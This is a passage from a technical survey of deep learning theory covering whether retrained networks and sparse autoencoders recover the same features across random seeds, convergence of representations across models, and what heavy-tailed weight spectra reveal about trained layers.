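$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\sum_{n=1}^N y_n\,(x_n\cdot v_i)\,(v_i\cdot x)}{\Lambda+(N+1)\lambda_i},$$

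where $\Lambda$ is the total variance of the inputs. With many examples, the denominator is close to $N\lambda_i$, and the formula becomes ordinary regression restricted to the $k$ directions learned so far. In numerical tests, the theory followed the actual training closely.

This is a specific algorithm derived for a task in which the input directions need not be equivalent. But the simplified transformer has a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and most of its weights start at zero and stay there. The derivation also follows individual heads instead of averaging over many units. These heads interact only through the error that the active ones leave.

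Induction heads would be harder to derive. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Researchers discovered them by inspecting trained language models. An induction head usually depends on another head in an earlier layer, so a derivation would have to explain how the two layers develop together. Kunin and colleagues' theory covers only two-layer networks and attention models of the kind just described, and they say its main limitation is that it doesn't cover deeper networks. The scaling method of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel does cover attention heads, but it doesn't derive the steps of an algorithm.

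Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular addition is small and handcrafted, yet theory works unusually well there, largely because of the symmetry of the addition table. Nobody has a comparable list of exact symmetries for natural language.

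## Does training the same network again produce the same features?

Networks that differ only in their random seed usually reach nearly the same loss, but they can acquire different skills. Very wide ones also give nearly the same output on individual inputs. The evidence about single features is harder to interpret, because the main tool for finding features returns a different set each time researchers apply it to the same network. Differences between seeds matter because a theory of the typical network describes an individual one only for self-averaging quantities, whose relative variation between seeds vanishes as networks grow.

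### One energy, many arrangements

In a spin glass, the energy is self-averaging but the arrangement of the atoms isn't. Some pairs of atoms have their lowest energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, and which pairs are which is random. If three atoms have lower energy when each pair is opposite, at most two of the three pairs can be opposite at once. Six of the eight possible arrangements achieve this, so these six tie for the lowest energy. Physicists call this kind of conflict frustration. A large sample contains a vast number of such conflicts and can settle into many different arrangements.

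The energy is still predictable, for much the same reason that averages over a gas are. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, divide a large sample into large blocks. The blocks have independent random interactions and barely affect each other, so the variance of the free energy per atom, a version of the energy that accounts for temperature, falls as $1/N$ for $N$ atoms.

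To compare two arrangements $s$ and $s'$ of the same sample, physicists compute their overlap,

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,s'_i,$$

which is 1 for identical arrangements and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where every atom interacts with every other, the distribution of overlaps differs from sample to sample however large the samples are, as both *Spin Glasses* and *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses* explain. Castellani and Cavagna call it a challenging open problem whether the same picture holds when atoms interact only with near neighbors. But the solved model is enough to show that a precise theory of the energy need not say how any one sample is organized. A network's loss could likewise be the same for every seed while its internal structure varies.

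### Loss, outputs and individual answers

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared networks of different widths, using a form of mean-field scaling so that features changed during training at every width. On the generated photographs of CIFAR-5M, classifiers with a width of only 128 behaved almost like the widest ones for a full pass through the five million images. Similar agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. These widths are within the range developers use.

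Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images, and the distributions of their units' signals matched even after training had made them non-Gaussian. Their layers' kernels also converged as the width grew, as mean-field theory predicts.

On ImageNet and on text, narrower networks closely matched the wide ones early in training and then gradually fell behind. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues separated two causes. The first is variation between seeds, which shrinks with width (its variance falls as one over the width) and disappears when the outputs of many networks are averaged. The second is a systematic error that remains after averaging, so an average over many narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one. On the harder tasks, this error was much larger than the variation between seeds. Narrow networks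 trained from different seeds can therefore produce similar outputs and still differ from the infinite-width limit.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly for language models. It retrained five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the originals. The seed determined both the initial weights and the composition of the batches of text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss during training.

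The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{same}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

On two sets of science questions, kappa ended at about 0.5. If each question has four equally common answers, two runs gave the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. They would also match that often if they agreed on half the questions and guessed independently on the rest, so a kappa of 0.5 could reflect guessing rather than different knowledge.

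Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing different runs' full probability distributions over the next token. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. Until about step 16 of 143,000, the networks gave almost uniform predictions, so they agreed trivially. By step 256 they had all learned how common each token is, and they agreed closely. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, and their predictions diverged sharply even though each network was getting better at prediction. After that, their predictions slowly converged again.

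The larger networks reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The networks disagreed most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The trained networks differed more on rare tokens than untrained ones do. The average loss hides these differences because common, easily predicted tokens make up most of the text.

### Skills that only some runs acquire

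An average over seeds is most misleading when the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs mostly succeeded at the longer sums and the others mostly failed, with few in between.

As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. A researcher who trains one network per size can therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds. There was also a real threshold. Successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

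Counting a sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure can create two groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer. This loss changes continuously with the network's predictions, and the two groups still appeared.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output weights of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 80 random restarts for each mixture. For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of exam questions made the difference:

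- With 5 percent exam questions, most restarts scored near zero.
- With 10 percent, one group stayed near zero and another reached 25 percent or more, which is the score for guessing among four answers.
- Above 20 percent, all 80 restarts scored around the guessing level or better.

The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored at about the guessing level or higher in every restart with only 10 percent exam questions. The groups differed mainly in whether a network had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That is a narrow skill, and the restarts left most of the pretrained network in place, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much knowledge varies between complete training runs.

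In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal cause using the ten Pythia runs at each size. In one task, the network reads a sequence and then the same sequence without its last token, which it has to supply. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million solved this by the end of training, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful runs acquired the skill at different times, on average earlier in larger networks. The probability of the right token typically jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

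At the same moment, several attention heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating it on a few relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier network gained most of the skill, so it had lacked little besides those patterns.

An artificial task suggests why the timing is random. The network read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. It learned the output bits abruptly, one after another, in an order that depended on the seed. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the network's attention toward the correct input bits, it learned the whole task almost immediately. This fits the earlier analysis of products of three inputs, where each weight receives only a tiny gradient until the others have grown, so small differences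 in the initial weights can greatly change how long each bit takes to learn.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the runs score 1 on a task and the rest score 0. The mean is $p$, which no run scores, and the relative variance over seeds is

$$R = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This is the insurer's formula for a company with a single policy. It doesn't include the network's width, so a wider network is more predictable only if it is more likely to succeed. $R$ is 1 when half the runs succeed, 0.11 when nine in ten do and 0.01 when 99 in 100 do. Castellani and Cavagna make the same point about disordered magnets. A quantity whose distribution has two peaks is not self-averaging, and its average is a poor guide to its actual values.

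### Why matching kernels can hide different features

Wide networks may have the same kernels and still represent the input through different units. Suppose two units in one network have activities $u$ and $v$, where $u$ responds to cats and $v$ to outdoor scenes. In another network, the two units have activities $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. The contribution of each pair to the kernel is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(u+v)(u'+v') + (u-v)(u'-v')\bigr] = uu' + vv',$$

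which is the same for both networks. Any measure that depends only on the kernel treats them as identical, although only the first has a unit for cats.

Researchers look for individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activity of the first. If $h$ is the vector of activities in one layer of a language model, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

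Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Usually $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry of $z$ counts as a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives its direction in the space of activities. These directions make up the autoencoder's dictionary.

Sparsity can be used to choose between the two descriptions above. For an input with a cat indoors, where $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the first description needs one active feature, while the second needs two, each with an activity of 0.71. But if cats and outdoor scenes always occurred together, there would be no reason in the data to separate them.

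The language model's seed affects what the model learns. The autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its seed affects the result too, but only by changing how researchers describe what the model learned. When two autoencoders trained on the same model disagree, the model cannot have caused the difference.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the autoencoder's seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the matching with the highest overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. That threshold is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would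 typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

Separately trained autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia with 160 million parameters, and 30 percent for the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had a clear meaning, so a single autoencoder misses some interpretable features.

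Later studies report figures from 1 to 75 percent, partly because their methods differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) required two features to be each other's closest match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, varied the dictionary size and the source of the text.

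| Study | What differed between autoencoders | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed, 32,768 features, Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed, about 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed, 16,384 features, GPT-2 | About 75% on average |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Seed, several models | 1.1–3.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 5 million or 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | 2% |
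| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary size, from 4,096 features up to 131,072 | 69–73% found in all larger sizes |
| Peng and colleagues | Source of the text | 26–59% |

The results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder shouldn't be judged by reconstruction alone. With 5 million tokens, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as with 500 million, but had only 2 percent of the same features. They also proved that more data makes two autoencoders converge only if training approaches the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same features in some order. These conditions are demanding, and an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without meeting either of them.

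Averaging over autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with different seeds also hides a difference between two groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features returned in nearly every run, while a smaller group returned in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing the unstable features had little effect. Even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their rarity, the reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened much less than when they removed stable features.

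The unstable features also had some structure. Their directions lay mostly in a part of the activity space that was similar from seed to seed, though each autoencoder divided it up differently, much as the two networks above describe the same plane with different axes. This part had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize unstable directions in one autoencoder, and it worked almost as well on others, which would be unlikely if the overlap were accidental.

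To explain which features return, Peng and colleagues assume that a model's activity is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under this assumption, a good autoencoder with a limited dictionary recovers the most common features first, and only some of the rare ones fit in the remaining places. In their experiments on two text-embedding models, more common features were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose had also found that the most frequently active features tended to be the ones that all their autoencoders shared.

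*How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports the lowest match rates, but those rates changed in almost the same way for every pair of seeds as the researchers deleted more of a language model's weights. The standard deviation was less than 0.2 percentage points in most conditions. The whole set of features can therefore have reproducible properties even if hardly any single feature is reproducible.

### Features of retrained models

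All these experiments kept the language model fixed, so they don't show whether a retrained model has the same features. A direction in one model has no fixed counterpart in a separately trained one, so researchers have to match features by whether they are active on the same inputs. They also need several autoencoders for each model, to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders themselves. Ten retrained Pythia models with five autoencoders each would allow such a test.

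Transformers trained on modular addition from different seeds can settle on different sets of frequencies while using the same method, so in this case the features do depend on the seed. For language, the evidence is more indirect. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with three million parameters from four seeds. They measured how the loss on each of many tokens in context responds to small changes in each of the 16 attention heads, and used the results to map the tokens. The four maps developed in similar ways and had very similar overall layouts, with the same kinds of tokens in the same regions. However, the comparison was mainly visual, and it grouped tokens rather than identifying features.

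Other researchers have asked whether quite different models converge. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the evidence for this hypothesis depends on how one measures similarity. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text.

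One common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the kernels of two layers across all inputs. Another counts shared neighbors. If $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ are the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the two models, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Unrelated models compared on 1,024 inputs with $k = 10$ would share about 1 percent of neighbors, whatever their width. Kernel alignment between unrelated models, however, grows with their width relative to the number of inputs, so wide models look alike even if they aren't. Researchers also often choose the best-matching pair of layers, which raises the score further for deep models.

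Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of images and texts and measuring how much similarity remained. The correction lowered the correlation between kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

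*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbors are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that two models share. This agreement also increased with ability after the correction, so convergence isn't confined to close neighbors.

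When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. But the models may still agree roughly on distances, because the requirement was strict. At the middle setting, a 5 percent difference in length removes more than 99 percent of a link's contribution.

This doesn't conflict with the matching kernels that Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues found, because they compared networks with the same architecture and data. Neither measure can be used to tell whether the features are the same, since the cat and outdoor networks above also match on every neighbor and distance.

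### Does scale make runs agree?

Loss, outputs and kernels come closest to self-averaging. They vary less between seeds as width grows, at least on the tasks tested so far. But harder tasks and longer training both require wider networks to keep the variation equally small. Developers usually increase width and training together, and researchers don't yet know whether runs become more alike when both increase.

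Whether a run learns a particular skill is not self-averaging near the size at which networks first learn it. Much larger networks are nearly certain to learn the skill, as they were with the repeated sequence. But larger networks also start to learn harder skills, and each of these may have its own range of sizes where success depends on the seed. If so, every scale will have some unpredictable skills, though not always the same ones.

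Paulo and Belrose found that training autoencoders for longer increases the overlap between the features found from different seeds, while using larger dictionaries reduces it. The reduction is to be expected if the additional dictionary entries go to rarer features. Common features may therefore become a dependable basis for a theory well before a complete list of features does.

The networks in these studies are also small by current standards. The Pythia runs go up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten language models with 7 billion parameters that differ only in their seed, but their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

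## What do heavy-tailed weight spectra reveal about learned structure?

Researchers can look for the effects of training in the weights of a single network, without retraining it or seeing its data. They often examine each layer's weight spectrum, the distribution of the weight matrix's squared singular values. Training changes this distribution in recognizable ways, and the changes help predict which of several similar networks performs best. But layers that have learned different features can have identical spectra, so a spectrum is at best a guide to how much a layer has learned.

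### The spectrum of a random matrix

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. The factors are its singular values, and the directions are its singular vectors. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers. Suppose the matrix has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, with $m$ no larger than $n$, and each weight has mean zero and variance $1/n$. If the matrix is large, its squared singular values $\lambda$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

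$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1\pm\sqrt{\gamma})^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m}{n}.$$

The density is zero outside the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. The spectrum runs from 0 to 4 for a square matrix, and from 0.25 to 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns. The spectrum is self-averaging, so a single large random matrix matches the formula closely.

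The sharp upper edge helps researchers detect patterns that training adds. For example, a random 512 × 512 matrix might gain a pattern that stretches one direction by a factor $s$ and maps all perpendicular directions to zero. If $s$ is greater than 1, random matrix theory predicts one value outside the bulk, at $(s+1/s)^2$. For $s = 3$, this value is 11.1, far above the edge at 4, although the pattern changes a typical weight by only 13 percent. If $s$ is less than 1, no value separates from the bulk.

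### From isolated spikes to a heavy tail

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) treated a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and compared its spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. They sorted these spectra into "5+1" phases, where the "+1" is a failure of training.

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur law |
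| Bleeding-out | A few values lie just past the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | A few values lie well clear of the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | A long tail, with no scale that separates signal from noise |
| Rank-collapse | One or a few huge values dominate, and most of the rest vanish |

The weight spectra of small or old networks typically had a bulk with spikes. Nearly all the large modern networks that Martin and Mahoney examined, including the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception, had heavy-tailed spectra. Martin and Mahoney could also move a small network through the phases by changing how it was trained. Reducing the number of examples per training step from 500 to 2 changed the spectra of its fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new images rose. An extreme penalty on large weights produced rank collapse.

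They describe the tail by a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 2$, a tenth of the values above any threshold in the tail are also above ten times that threshold. With $\alpha = 4$, only one in a thousand are. A common way to measure $\alpha$ is the Hill estimator, which uses the $k$ largest values in descending order:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

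For example, if the largest values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, then $k = 3$ gives $\alpha = 1.72$. The estimate depends on where the tail is assumed to start, which matters in the dispute over whether these tails are power laws at all.

### Predicting quality from the weights alone

According to Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, heavier tails indicate a better model because they reflect stronger correlations that the layer has learned from the data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published models without using any training or test data. They multiplied each layer's $\alpha$ by the logarithm of its largest squared singular value, averaged the products over layers and compared the result with the model's reported error. They made the same comparison for two ordinary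 measures of weight size. The table gives the fraction of the variation in error that each measure accounts for ($R^2$) in four series of image classifiers.

| Series | Models | Sum of squared weights (log) | Largest squared singular value (log) | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

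The weighted exponent did best in the two ResNet series, but the largest singular value alone did best in the other two. Three of the series have only four to six models, so small differences between columns mean little. Measures of size often missed badly trained models, and the plain average of $\alpha$ was more useful for finding them.

A power law isn't necessary for this kind of prediction. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple weight statistics to rank small image classifiers by accuracy, with an $R^2$ above 0.98, and released 120,000 such networks.

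Later tests showed that the result depends on which models one compares. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analyzed networks from a public competition and found a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Measures of the spectrum's shape, such as $\alpha$, worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when depths were mixed, while measures of its size showed the opposite pattern.

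In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) compared 28 measures on 51 published language models and 360 transformers that they trained for translation. Shape measures predicted test performance more consistently than size measures did. But power-law fits could be unstable, and for poorly trained models a power law with an exponential cutoff, $\lambda^{-\beta}e^{-c\lambda}$, was more robust.

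Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that a weight matrix's shape can also distort the fitted $\alpha$. The final layer of one of their image classifiers has a 512 by 100 weight matrix. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest value in the spectrum of a random matrix of that shape is only 6.7 times the smallest, whereas a square matrix has values down to nearly zero. The narrow range makes the fitted $\alpha$ too large, so a well-trained layer can look undertrained. They corrected this by averaging the spectra of smaller blocks that all had the same proportions, then used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model. After they deleted 80 percent of the weights, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 79, compared with 96 when they used uncorrected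 exponents.

### Is the tail a power law, and is the rest noise?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, challenged the claim that the tails follow a power law. The tail didn't follow one in three of their four main examples, and statistical tests ruled out a power law in six of eight further spectra. They concluded that $\alpha$ can be useful for comparing spectra but isn't a genuine property of the tail.

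Defenders of the power law blame some negative results on the fitting method. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) argue in *SETOL* that researchers can miss a power law if they don't estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together. This probably doesn't invalidate the tests by Thamm and colleagues, who used the same fitting software. Yang and colleagues also found that a power law with a cutoff fits many spectra better, so "heavy-tailed" is a safer description than "power law".

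Thamm and colleagues also examined the bulk. In a random matrix, neighboring singular values are rarely very close together. If one rescales the average gap to 1, a gap of size $g$ has a probability density of about

$$\frac{\pi g}{2}\,e^{-\pi g^2/4}.$$

Gaps in trained networks were statistically indistinguishable from this formula's predictions, even in large classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most singular vectors also looked random. The clear exceptions usually corresponded to the largest singular values, so Thamm and colleagues inferred that these contain most of what the network has learned.

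However, a layer can pass such tests and still contain useful learned structure. Thamm and colleagues trained a lazy network, whose weights barely moved, to 50.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost the same as before training, but when they reset that layer to its initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3 percent. The learned change was too small to see against the random weights and appeared only when they subtracted the initial weights from the final ones.

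Small singular values can matter too. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) deleted singular values from language models' weight matrices, a different tenth each time. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in Pythia's matrices that expand and contract the signal between attention layers, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the middle tenths. These matrices aren't square, so when their weights are random, their singular values have a lower edge above zero, and training can push values below it. A very small singular value means that the layer suppresses a direction in its input, which can be as useful as amplifying one.

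Fine-tuning made the small values more important. Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest tenth from the language model BERT before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions did not affect its accuracy, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. An exponent fitted to the upper tail would not reflect this change.

### Where heavy tails might come from

One might expect a heavy-tailed spectrum to need some very large individual weights, but trained networks generally have the tail without them. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, explain this with a family of random matrices called the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur ensemble. The probability of a set of $N$ eigenvalues is proportional to

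$$\prod_i e^{-V(\lambda_i)}\;\prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|^{\kappa/N}.$$

The function $V$ controls how large the eigenvalues are, and the second product makes them repel each other. The ensemble gives the usual Marchenko–Pastur law as $\kappa$ grows without limit, but when $\kappa$ stays finite, repulsion is weaker and the tail is heavier.

Structure in a matrix weakens repulsion. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with entries $a$ and $c$ on the diagonal and $b$ off it differ by

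$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2+4b^2}.$$

In a fully random matrix, the two eigenvalues nearly coincide only if $a$ is close to $c$ and $b$ is close to zero. If the matrix has to be diagonal, $b$ is always zero, so $a$ only has to be close to $c$.

Hodgkinson and colleagues identify three causes of heavy tails: correlations in the data, reduced randomness late in training, and structure that makes the eigenvectors less random. They argue that data can't be the only cause, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. As $\kappa$ falls from 5.5 to 0.001, their curves resemble the later phases of Martin and Mahoney's scheme. For weights, their ensemble predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff, which agrees with the better-fitting curves. But they choose $\kappa$ to match each spectrum, so the theory doesn't predict how heavy the tail will be for a given task.

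SETOL, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", also starts from the measured spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs treat the trained layer as a teacher and use statistical mechanics to estimate how well a typical student would agree with it. They derive versions of the earlier quality measures, associate ideal training with an exponent of $\alpha = 2$, and take a lower exponent as a sign of overfitting. They also propose a separate test of whether the squared singular values in the tail, suitably scaled, multiply to 1, as 4, 1 and 0.25 do. The two conditions agreed well in a small three-layer network. Most layers of large published models have exponents between 2 and 6, so few are ideal by the $\alpha = 2$ standard.

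*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the spectrum of trained weights from theory instead of starting from a measured one. In one of its two models, a student network with squaring units learns from noisy examples labelled by a similar teacher network. The student's output depends on its incoming weights $W$ only through the matrix $W^\top W$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $W$. The teacher's $i$th-largest eigenvalue scales as $i^{-g}$. Training in effect gives the student a noisy copy of the teacher's matrix, and weight decay then lowers all the eigenvalues by the same amount and sets any negative ones to zero.

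Each part of the resulting spectrum has a meaning. Values outside the bulk are features the student has learned, the bulk is noise it has fitted, and the teacher's remaining features are hidden in the bulk. With weak weight decay, the number of learned features is roughly

$$\Bigl(\frac{4P}{\Delta d}\Bigr)^{1/(2g)}$$

for $P$ examples with $d$ inputs and label noise of variance $\Delta$. With 20,000 examples, 800 inputs, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, this is about 14, and four times as much data would double it. More features don't always mean a smaller error, however. With too little weight decay, the noise in the bulk can grow fast enough to raise the error while new features are still emerging.

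With enough data, the student's spectrum has a heavy tail with $\alpha = 1 + 1/g$, so $g = 1$ gives an exponent of 2. This tail comes from the power law that Defilippis and colleagues assumed in the teacher, so their calculation explains how training uncovers an existing tail but not why real tasks would have one. It also requires $g > 1/2$, which keeps $\alpha$ below 3, while many layers of real networks have larger fitted exponents. Simulations agreed closely with the theory, although part of the derivation is a conjecture. The theory also describes the best solution rather than the path of training.

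### The free-energy formula

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, looked for a statistical reason why spectra should predict performance at all. They started from the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels given the network's features, averaged over possible final-layer weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and a low value indicates features that suit the task. They showed that, for comparing models trained on the same data, one can calculate it from the final weight matrix alone:

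$$F = \frac{c}{2m}\operatorname{Tr}(W^\top W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det(W^\top W) + \frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{c}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs and $c$ sets the expected size of the weights. The derivation assumes that the network is trained with squared error and ends with the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. Large language models usually don't fit their training data exactly, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover them.

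The rank correlation between $F$ and accuracy was −0.71 across many ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Six models are too few to be convincing, because random orderings would give correlations at least as strong, in either direction, about 18 percent of the time for Pythia and 10 percent for Qwen3.5. The formula failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off units before the final layer during training. Wilson and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between $F$ and test error during training, but for the image classifiers they set $c$ using the training step with the lowest test error, so that version requires test data.

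The formula is also weaker support for heavy tails than the paper's title suggests. When one chooses the best $c$ for a given matrix, $F$ is a constant plus

$$\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}.$$

This is smallest when all the $\lambda_i$ are equal. Four values of 1 give zero, while 4, 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.22. For a fixed average, a more even spectrum therefore gives a lower value than a heavier-tailed one. Wilson and colleagues define "heaviness" by a ratio that, in their simplest case, is proportional to the average $\lambda$, so their optimal heaviness mainly describes the size of the weights. Once the ratio is optimal, a larger $\kappa$ lowers $F$, and $\kappa$ rose as the Pythia models trained. In the ensemble of Hodgkinson and colleagues, a larger $\kappa$ goes with less structure and a lighter tail.

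### What a rotation leaves unchanged

All these measures have a limit that better fits can't remove. One can write any weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$, where $S$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ contain the singular vectors. Multiplying $W$ by rotations $Q$ and $R$ gives

$$QWR = (QU)\,S\,(R^\top V)^\top,$$

which has the same singular values. Reordering rows or columns also leaves them unchanged. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights, but its spectrum contains only 512 numbers. The other 261,632 degrees of freedom are in the singular vectors.

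Rotating a layer usually changes what the network computes. $R$ changes which input directions the layer responds to, and $Q$ mixes the units' signals before the nonlinear function acts on them. For example, the earlier staircase target depends only on inputs 1, 2 and 3 out of 100. If a network has learned this target, swapping its first-layer weights for those inputs with its weights for inputs 57, 58 and 59 leaves its tail exponents, norms and free energy unchanged. But the network then computes the same staircase from irrelevant inputs, and its output has no correlation with the target.

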